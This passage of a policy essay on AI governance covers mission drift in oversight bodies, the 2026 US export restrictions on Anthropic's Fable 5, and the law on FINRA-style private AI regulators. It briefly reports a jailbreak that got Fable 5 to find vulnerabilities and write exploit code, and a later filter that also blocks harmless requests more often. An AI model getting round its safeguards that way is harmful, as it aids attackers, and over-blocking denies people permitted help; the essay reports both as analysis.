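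The board's remit has also grown. Turner reports that members have ruled on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement and will, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling whole accounts. This looks more like adaptation than drift, because Meta welcomed both changes. In May 2026, Meta also committed to fund the board through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026).

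### Research ethics boards

An institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people in the United States. These boards consist mainly of researchers from the institution doing the research, with at least one outsider and one non-scientist. Congress required them in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Critics have complained for years about "mission creep", meaning that the boards spread from dangerous experiments to harmless work and from ethics to paperwork. *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (Gunsalus et al., 2006) makes this argument.

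Part of the trouble is that a key term, "minimal risk", is not precisely defined. Much depends on whether a study meets this standard, which federal rules explain by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (Shah et al., 2004) asked 188 board chairs to classify common procedures on children under the same federal rules. For an allergy skin test, 23 per cent chose minimal risk, 43 per cent a minor increase over it, and 27 per cent more than a minor increase.

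Once a board has settled on an interpretation of a rule, it tends to keep it. The sociologist Laura Stark observed board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members relied on "local precedents", their own past decisions about similar studies. This kept each board fairly consistent with itself, but boards at different institutions could still disagree. *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes how Green and colleagues submitted one low-risk study to 43 sites in the veterans' health system. Of these, 31 gave it a full review, 10 gave it a quicker review, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

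The best evidence that boards have strayed into policy comes from an experiment. Under federal rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of a study's findings on public policy as a risk. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985), in *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research*, sent invented proposals to 157 boards. The proposals varied in political sensitivity and in whether they raised ethical problems such as deception. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive ones, and when a sensitive proposal had no ethical problem, the main reason they gave was the possible political impact of the findings. So some members were deciding what society should find out, which the rules did not allow. The experiment is four decades old, and boards today may behave differently.

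Fear probably also makes boards stricter, without anyone telling them to be. In 2001 federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. A board risks a shutdown like this if it approves a study that kills someone, but only frustrates a researcher if it delays a harmless survey.

Historians objected for decades to boards that wanted to approve their interviews in advance. The government proposed changes in 2011, and in 2017 sixteen federal departments and agencies agreed on a revised rule that excluded oral history. The revised rule took effect for most purposes in 2019. As the model would suggest, a rule is hard to correct when so many agencies must agree. But universities had also chosen to extend review to research that federal rules didn't cover, and boards that reviewed this research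 because their institutions asked them to hadn't drifted.

The literature on mission creep is biased because researchers wrote much of it, and they notice a needless delay far more readily than a dangerous study that was approved. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found plenty of evidence that boards were inconsistent with one another, but no good measure of how well they protect participants. Without such a measure, it is hard to say how much of the extra strictness was a mistake.

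### The Fable 5 restrictions

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one.

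At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence, with immediate effect, before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either of two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but he didn't explain how.

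Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment. The letters take effect without the public comment period that a new rule would normally need. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed Lutnick's letter and that the law didn't require them to.

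The legal argument depends on how broadly the words "export" and "release" can be read. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the department had said that potential access to a technology was not a release of it, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. It could also say that Congress gave it power over emerging technologies because nobody could list them in advance. On that view, the letter was a lawful adaptation to a new kind of danger.

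The House's behaviour counts against that view, since in January 2026 it had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the bill as a sign that the House didn't think existing law already covered such use, although he finds the overall legal framework at least plausible. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and a judge might have settled the question, but the company dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the department's reading of the law remains untested.

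The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but outsiders can repeat them. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself.

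The department's decision to shut off the model was hard to read as a precedent. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to withdraw a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Yet Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Other developers therefore learned that the department could shut off a model, but not what would lead it to do so.

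The restrictions ended through negotiation. Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. But the executive order Trump had signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release, and gave officials no power to approve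 them.

OpenAI had no such letter, but when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, it did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers", a policy choice OpenAI itself later made with GPT-6 Astra. In July, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the voluntary scheme. That answer gave developers good reason to treat the scheme as compulsory.

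Drift describes these events better than capture, which fits poorly because both developers objected to how the government had acted. The case for adaptation also has some merit. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the department's approach at the July hearing, but a statute to reverse it would need either majorities in both chambers and the signature of the president, whose own Commerce Secretary had sent the letter, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. As in the model, the officials were fairly safe from being overruled as long as one principal with a veto preferred what they had done.

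The missing standard may now come from the companies. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic wants the framework to become a basis for binding rules across the industry. The criteria are sensible, but somebody still has to choose the score at which the government steps in, and a low threshold would subject the companies drafting the scale to more intervention.

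## What the law allows a private body to decide

Anthropic and its partners hope that governments will make their jailbreak scale binding. Several developers want to go further and create a private body that writes and enforces binding rules. Such a body is legally called a self-regulatory organisation, and the usual model is FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. American courts let such a body do a great deal as long as a public agency can overrule it. The courts disagree about whether the agency must act before the body's decisions take effect or can wait for an appeal.

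### The 2026 proposals

The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published on 14 July 2026, calls for an American "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that met certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among the developers "if deemed necessary", though Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that. Setting the pass mark and slowing down the industry are both policy decisions, although he describes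 the approach as technically focused.

Others had similar ideas at about the same time. Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and in June Google published a version it called a "FARO". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also want bodies that set standards and certify compliance, and that can limit access to models they consider too dangerous.

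A few days after Hassabis's essay, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. One of their anonymous sources said Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards alongside the AI companies. Because banks are likely targets for hackers, this would give some potential victims a say, but not others, such as hospital patients.

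Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. In early September the administration was reportedly still considering the idea. The White House Accord later that month relied on separate promises from six companies and created no industry-wide body.

A compulsory version would need a new law. The executive order of 2 June, which set up the government's voluntary scheme, expressly doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains. The order also leaves the final decision about which models it covers to a public official, the director of the National Security Agency, whereas Hassabis would let his private body make the equivalent decision.

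### How FINRA makes a rule and disciplines a member

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 firms, whose fees provide most of its budget of more than $1.3 billion. Since 1983 the law has required nearly all brokers to join. *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan 2026) describes FINRA's procedures in detail. Ryan used to be a senior enforcement official at FINRA and now works for a group that litigates against agency power. He considers the whole arrangement unconstitutional, but the procedures he describes are on the public record.

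| Stage | Who acts | What the SEC does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a rule | FINRA proposes the text | Must approve most rules before they take effect, and can rewrite them |
| Investigating | FINRA's staff demand documents and testimony | Usually nothing |
| Settling or charging | The staff drop the case, send a private warning, negotiate a penalty or file a complaint | Usually nothing |
| Hearing | One FINRA employee and two volunteers from the industry decide by majority vote | Usually nothing |
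| First appeal | A council of volunteers from inside and outside the industry decides | Usually nothing |
| Second appeal | The SEC decides | Considers the case afresh, and can uphold, change or cancel the penalty |
| Last appeal | A federal appeals court decides | Has its findings of fact treated with great deference |

The SEC therefore sees nearly every rule before it binds anyone, but it sees very few penalties. More than 90 per cent of enforcement actions end in a settlement, and a member who settles gives up the right to appeal. FINRA penalises at least several hundred firms and people in a typical year. About two dozen of those penalties follow a contested decision, and at most a handful of these reach the SEC.

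The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a similar regulator for company auditors, brought several hundred disciplinary cases in its first two decades, and the SEC received appeals in nine of them. Members may settle because they are guilty or because they expect the SEC to agree with the regulator, so these figures don't prove that the SEC's supervision is weak.

An AI developer would have an even stronger reason to settle. A broker under investigation can usually keep trading, but a developer with a finished model loses sales every week the dispute lasts, while its rivals catch up. A body with FINRA's procedures would probably settle most of its cases without a public official reviewing them.

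### The coal cases and the rubber stamp

The US Constitution limits how far the government can hand its power to private parties without supervising them. Lawyers call this limit the private nondelegation doctrine, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two cases about coal.

The federal law in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers, and bound smaller producers to the result. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress then revised the law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked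 under the commission's authority.

The supervision can be light. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a fund that pays for telephone and internet service in places where it would otherwise be too expensive. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set each carrier's contribution. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court said this didn't matter as long as the figures could not take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". Under the FCC's rules, 14 days of silence count as consent.

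A private body can do nearly all the thinking behind a rule without violating the Constitution. Suppose an AI body proposes banning the sale of any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, and an agency with no testers of its own approves the rule the next morning. The agency is legally responsible for the rule, and Congress can call its officials to a hearing if hospitals start losing their records. But the private body has chosen how much danger the public will bear. Private nondelegation therefore does little to keep a private body from making policy, although it does ensure that a public official could have refused.

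### Expelled brokers and doped horses

FINRA's power to expel members has come closer to exceeding the constitutional limit than its power to propose rules. In 2023 it scheduled a fast-track hearing to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage that had been fighting FINRA's disciplinary cases for years. Because brokers must belong to FINRA, expulsion would have put Alpine out of business.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the process. Judge Walker wrote that FINRA's position would create an odd loophole, because Congress could give major executive power to a private employee whom the president neither appoints nor can remove, but could not give it to a government official on the same terms. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that he treated FINRA's private status as decisive for one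 part of his argument and irrelevant for another.

In 2024 the same court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member through its fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). FINRA still operates, but it has to wait for the SEC's review before it imposes its harshest penalty, expulsion.

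Horse racing has produced a sharper disagreement. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, struck this down because the FTC could not review the authority's policy judgments. Congress then let the FTC rewrite the rules, which moved the fight to enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to think again in the light of *Consumers' Research*, and they came to opposite conclusions:

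- The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025. A racing penalty is open to review by an administrative judge and possibly the FTC, and the FTC could also make a rule requiring the authority to ask permission before it brings any case.
- The Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers again on 11 June 2026, as Foretek (2026), in *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*, reported. The authority can investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC, and its penalties apply at once unless an official decides to suspend them. By the time the FTC gets involved, a trainer may have settled to avoid the expense.

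Few FINRA cases reach the SEC, which suggests that the Fifth Circuit better describes what happens in practice. The Sixth Circuit also has a fair point, because the challengers attacked the whole law and so had to show that it could never operate lawfully. As of June, a third appeals court had still not reconsidered its own ruling, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the federal government wants it to overturn the Fifth Circuit's decision. The justices were due to consider these requests in the autumn of 2026. If they hear the case this term, a ruling by the summer of 2027 would settle much of what an AI body could legally do.

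The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* urges the Court to go further and hold that the racing authority's directors exercise so much federal power that they are officers of the United States. Only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint such officers. If the Court agreed, an AI body elected by developers would probably be unlawful, no matter how closely an agency supervised it.

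Congress could avoid the private nondelegation problem by making the body public. Courts consider more than a body's label when deciding whether it is public. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes, because Congress had created it for public goals and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. Congress may delegate much more to a public body. It need only supply an "intelligible principle", and the Court has accepted an instruction as loose as setting "fair and equitable" prices. A public AI body could therefore lawfully make a good deal of policy, but it would appeal much less to developers because they couldn't choose its leaders.

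### Publishing results, setting a threshold, barring a release

How closely a public agency must supervise a private body depends on the power the body exercises. Publishing test results needs the least supervision. If developers submit their models voluntarily and the body only reports their scores, it compels no one. A bad score may still drive customers away, but so may a bad review in a magazine. Demanding a model under threat of a fine would need closer supervision, because the Fifth Circuit regards investigations and penalties as work for the executive branch.

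A release threshold that binds developers is a rule, so the agency must approve it before it takes effect. Hassabis's plan would need to change because, once passing the tests becomes compulsory, the body can't tighten the pass mark every quarter on its own authority. But agency approval needn't be slow, since the FCC sets its contribution figure every quarter from a private company's estimates. An agency could also approve a method once, specify that the pass mark must match what a skilled hacker can do unaided, and let the body replace leaked test questions.

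The power to bar a release is the hardest to give to a private body. A bar resembles Alpine's expulsion because a few months off the market may use up most of a model's commercial life. The safest reading of the cases is that the body may recommend a bar, which takes effect only if the agency agrees. Waiting for the agency leaves a possibly dangerous model in use if it is already on sale, and harms the developer if models need a pass before they can be sold. Congress would have to decide whether to require a pass before sale and set a deadline for the agency's decision, perhaps a few days. It could also let the agency, rather than the body, order an emergency halt.

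### When competitors agree

A body run by developers also has an antitrust problem, because agreements between competitors can break the law even if their purpose is safety. A connection to government doesn't automatically excuse them.

The leading case is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Most members of the state's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent them dozens of letters telling them to stop. The FTC treated this as unfair competition, and the board claimed immunity as an arm of the state. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a body controlled by people active in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of particular decisions, rather than merely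 have the power to do so, and must be able to veto or change them. It must not itself compete in the market.

This is stricter than *Consumers' Research*, where consent counted no matter how freely the agency gave it. California could not let a board of AI developers set release thresholds without supervising the board. But the ruling applies to states. A federal AI body would depend on an exemption from Congress, and Thomas's design includes one.

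The exemption matters most in the voluntary phase that Hassabis wants to begin with, when no statute would protect the developers. Courts often tolerate joint technical standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A coordinated slowdown would be much riskier because it resembles an agreement among rivals to limit production. Thomas suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust claims. A slowdown would then at least need the support of an elected official.

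### Europe's limit on discretion

European judges have come closer to asking how much policy a private body makes. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged its bill under a scheme that taxed steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run the scheme. The European Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion that could amount to making economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution.

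The court later applied this to public agencies, and in 2014 it had to decide how much discretion they could have. A European law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Britain objected that deciding when markets were in danger and how to respond involved a great deal of discretion.

The court upheld the power. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that crossed borders, and only if national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its measures expired unless it renewed them. Many European lawyers think the ruling loosened *Meroni*. Britain had a point, since no formula can identify a threat to financial stability, but the law specified in advance what ESMA was protecting and when it could step in.

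European and American case law differ on which powers an AI body can most easily be given. In the United States, setting a release threshold is fairly easy to make lawful, because an agency can sign it, while barring a release is hard. Under *Meroni*, choosing the threshold is legally suspect, because it settles how much risk is acceptable. Temporarily barring a model for crossing a threshold that legislators had set would be much easier to defend. The European approach fits the distinction between policy and administration better, but it requires legislators to specify an acceptable level of risk, which they may not be able to do.

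### Whether a private body is still worth having

Thomas points out that Congress has repeatedly let self-regulatory organisations in finance, energy and elsewhere pay high salaries, charge the industry for their costs and skip the usual procedures for making rules, but has never given a regulator that combination of powers. He accepts that Congress could in theory do so for AI, letting an agency pay engineers about $1 million a year. The agency could then do the whole job itself, instead of approving all of a private body's important decisions.

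His design also aims to prevent the private body from writing a few mild rules and then stopping. The supervising agency could order the body to propose a rule on a named subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The agency could also enforce the rules directly. These powers would keep the body subordinate to the agency, which should satisfy most judges.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, Frazier (2026) doubts that the advantages would last. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said that government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. By 1975 Congress had decided that the exchanges and brokers needed much closer supervision, and it greatly expanded the SEC's power over their rules and penalties. Frazier expects the same with AI. The body may be unconstitutional unless it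 is closely supervised, but close supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was supposed to avoid. In the abstract of his academic paper on the subject, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, he calls the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

This dilemma is real for bars and fines but seems weaker for rules, which can be signed within days. Frazier would split the work among several specialised private bodies. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The federal testing centre, then still called CAISI, would define which models the regime covers and set a minimum standard for evaluations. An agency would either make decisions to punish a developer or stop a release itself,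 or promptly review them before they took effect.

Frazier's plan has the considerable merit of putting the main policy choices in public hands. It may not be faster, though, because a general-purpose model that can write malicious code and plan laboratory work would need approval from at least two bodies with two supervisors. Frazier also wants evaluators to compete, and he admits developers might shop around for the most lenient one.

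In the Washington Examiner, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy proposes a compromise that would "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal supervisor would approve binding rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Hoefer worries about capture because an AI body might start with only a handful of member firms, whereas FINRA has more than 3,200. He would therefore bar members from setting the membership threshold and end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

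The slogan is a good summary of what American courts allow, but it has the same weakness as Woodrow Wilson's distinction between politics and administration. Experts who choose the tests and recommend the pass mark shape the decision before the supervisor makes it. A supervisor who can't run the tests will find it hard to disagree with them, so some public money has to pay for testers who work for the supervisor.

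Steele (2026), a critic from the left, would accept a self-regulatory organisation as part of AI regulation but never as the whole of it. His Roosevelt Institute paper, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. This danger would remain even with an active supervisor, because the supervisor can correct the rules that members propose but may not notice the ones they leave out. Its power to demand a rule helps only if someone outside the industry knows which rules are missing.

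### Boards and trusts

These limits on delegation do not apply to a company's own board or to a trust that appoints some of its directors. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee hold no government power, since their authority comes from the company's own documents and from company law. If OpenAI's committee bars the sale of any OpenAI model scoring above 60, it makes a policy choice that affects millions of people, but nobody could challenge it under the private nondelegation doctrine. Antitrust law also generally lets a company hold back its own product, although the committees of several developers could face antitrust liability if they agreed on the same threshold.

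Turning the White House Accord into law would not necessarily change this. Since 2002, federal law has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have audit committees of independent directors, and those committees still govern only their own companies. External auditors are a harder case. If Congress required an auditor's approval before a model could be released, a private firm could keep another company's product off the market, and a court might well ask which public official could overrule the auditor.

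## Writing a mandate that leaves policy to others

American law lets a supervised private regulator do nearly all the work of developing a rule, and it barely restricts what a company's own committee may decide. Keeping either body out of policymaking therefore depends on its mandate. Drafters have several ways to do this, each of which prevents some kinds of drift into policymaking but has drawbacks.

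### The drafting tools

The simplest tool is a list of powers. A mandate might let a body demand a model for testing, publish what it finds and hold back a release for up to 60 days, and bar it from doing anything else. This stops the body from expanding into new fields. The mandate can also discourage informal pressure by providing that only written, published orders count, because a member who phones a developer to suggest a smaller release is then plainly exceeding their powers. But the body can't respond to a danger nobody listed. Drafters who had only chatbots in mind would probably have left out AI agents that break into other companies' systems.

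A mandate can list reserved matters, which are questions the body may not decide, and specify who will decide them. These might include whether a developer may take extra risks because a competitor is ahead, or whether banks or hospitals get a powerful security tool first. This keeps members from filling gaps with their own values, but policy questions, such as which test to use for biological risk, often look technical when they arise.

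Reserving a question is useful only if somebody answers it, so the mandate also needs to require the body to send reserved questions to a named principal, perhaps within 14 days and with the evidence. Without this duty, members could avoid a hard question by not referring it, and the default would stand. The mandate should also specify what happens to the model in the meantime, because a principal who doesn't want to answer can delay for a very long time. When Meta's Oversight Board, of its own accord, sent the length of Donald Trump's suspension back to Facebook, he stayed suspended while Facebook worked out an answer.

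Numerical thresholds prevent members from choosing a level of risk under the guise of interpreting a word like "unreasonable". But thresholds go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many legal thresholds were based on model characteristics and predated "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. Those thresholds would have missed some models that were clearly at the frontier. Thresholds can also cover too many models, because a frontier model is ordinary a year later. A small firm may then have to follow rules that legislators wrote for very large ones.

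Under propose-and-approve, the body drafts a rule and the principal signs it. This prevents a series of rulings from becoming a rule that no principal has seen. But the process takes time, and a principal without its own testers will tend to sign whatever the body sends.

Finally, a court or panel can cancel decisions that go beyond the body's powers. How well this works depends on the wording of the mandate. Review also favours developers, because a developer whose model the body has barred has the money and motive to sue, while people at risk, such as hospital patients, may never learn that the body approved a dangerous model. Members who fear lawsuits will therefore lean towards approval unless the mandate also lets organisations that represent people at risk bring a case.

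### Expiry dates

Most of these tools do little once a body has drifted and one of its principals likes the result. In the earlier example, a trust wanted a strictness of 80 and investors wanted 40, and the trust kept the body at 75 by refusing to return to the agreed 55. Suppose instead that every interpretation the members adopt expires after two years, and that the standard then returns to 55 unless both principals renew the interpretation. The investors prefer 55 to 75, so they would decline to renew, and the trust could not block the return to 55.

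Every other position lapses too. The trust will renew only figures of 55 or higher, since those are at least as close to 80 as 55 is. The investors will renew only figures from 25 to 55, so 55 is the only figure both accept.

This also undoes useful adaptation. Suppose the members moved to 75 because new models could guide a novice through laboratory work, and this news changed both principals' minds. The trust now wants 95 and the investors want 60, so both think 55 is too lax. But 60 is closer to 55 than to 75, so the investors still decline to renew, and the standard falls to 55. If the two negotiate before the deadline, the investors will accept at most 65, which is as far from 60 as 55 is.

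The effect of an expiry clause depends on what happens when the standard lapses. Some clauses end the whole scheme, as would the five-year limit that the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer proposes for a compulsory AI regulator. In the example, ending the scheme means a strictness of 0. The original investors want 40, which is 35 points from 75 and 40 points from 0, so they would rather renew at 75, and the drift would remain. They could threaten not to renew, because the trust would lose far more than they would, but the threat would be a bluff. A clause that ends the body is therefore a poor check on moderate drift, and if the threat leads to expiry, there is no oversight at all. It seems better to let interpretations expire on staggered dates while the body and its original standard continue.

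### Tucker's checklist

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has written what amounts to a checklist for mandates. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, is concerned with agencies that are insulated from day-to-day politics, such as central banks, and he asks first whether legislators should create one at all. He sets three conditions:

- The public broadly agrees on the purpose.
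- There is a problem of credible commitment, meaning that politicians who promise a policy will be tempted to abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about high-level values or about who gains and who loses.

Expertise isn't a sufficient reason to let a governing body make policy. *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

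A body that keeps models from helping novices make biological weapons would probably meet these conditions. Hardly anyone wants novices to have such weapons, and a politician might well be tempted to approve a popular model too readily before an election. A body that set the pace of AI development would not meet them, because people disagree about the right pace and the choice affects who keeps their job.

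Tucker argues that a legislature delegating to an agency should set a clear objective after public debate, and that outsiders should be able to monitor whether the agency meets it. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker 2020) contrasts a rule that banks must hold capital of at least a given percentage of their assets with a standard that they must remain "safe and sound". Tucker accepts that an agency may need discretion over its methods, but he wants a rule for the objective, because a promise to pursue something vague is "hardly commitment at all".

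He also thinks that legislators should understand what they have delegated. Most could explain to a voter why low inflation is good, but he doubts they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate", on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend. By the same test, a legislature that writes into law a benchmark score it cannot explain has left the choice to whoever designed the benchmark.

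Several other items on the list would be easy to adopt. Members should deliberate and then have one vote each. They should publish the principles that will guide their discretion, and they should interfere with people's freedom no more than the objective requires. An agency with several missions should have a separate committee for each, and most members of each committee should serve on no other. An AI body that covered both hacking and biology would need two committees. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, adds that the principal should plan in advance how it will monitor the agency, and should object publicly if the agency fails to carry out its mandate. A duty to object would make it harder for a principal to quietly welcome an agency's drift from its mandate.

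Tucker also wants everyone to know before an emergency what happens when an agency could help but has reached the limit of its powers. Elected politicians might formally extend those powers for a time. The Commerce Department's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 are a good argument for settling this early.

Monitoring is the hardest item for AI, because nobody can publish a monthly rate of catastrophes. Tucker had a similar problem in finance. He found no monitorable objective for managing the credit cycle, so he proposed a target for resilience instead. Politicians would choose or approve the degree of stress that the financial system must withstand, and officials would hold banks to it. An AI mandate could likewise specify what a model's safeguards must withstand, for example 100 hours of attack by skilled testers, which somebody can check before release. Tucker calls banking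 supervision a "trust us" regime because the supervisors' aims are vague and they don't publish the state of each bank, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. An AI body that kept its findings secret for security reasons would have the same weakness.

Tucker's conditions may be too demanding for AI. If legislators can't agree on a clear objective, he would keep the matter under political control. That makes sense when politicians would run the policy themselves if they didn't delegate it. But frontier AI companies are already making these decisions, and they would continue to do so.

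### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the fullest working example of a body with a mandate that leaves policy to others. This California nonprofit coordinates the internet's naming system, which includes deciding who runs the addresses that end in .org or .music. That role could give it enormous power over what people publish, because a website that loses its name is very hard to find.

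ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) address that danger in the first article. ICANN's mission is to keep the internet's system of names and numbers stable and secure, and it "shall not act outside its Mission". It may not regulate the services that use domain names, or the content they carry, outside the express terms of that mission. The bylaws also state that no government has given ICANN regulatory authority.

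At ICANN, the affected groups develop policy separately from the board. For endings such as .com, they do so through the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which includes the companies that run and sell domain names as well as business and non-commercial users. If a supermajority of the GNSO's council backs a recommendation, ICANN's board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board (at least 11 of its 16 voting directors) finds it against the interests of ICANN or its community. If the recommendation has less support on the council, a simple majority of the board can reject it. ICANN carries out the policy but can mostly only accept it or send it back, whereas FINRA, the brokers' regulator, writes rules that a public agency approves.

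Before the board adopts a policy that substantially affects third parties, it must give at least 21 days' notice and let people comment on the proposal and on one another's comments. If the proposal affects public policy, the board must also ask a committee of governments for its opinion. Afterwards it publishes its reasons and each director's vote.

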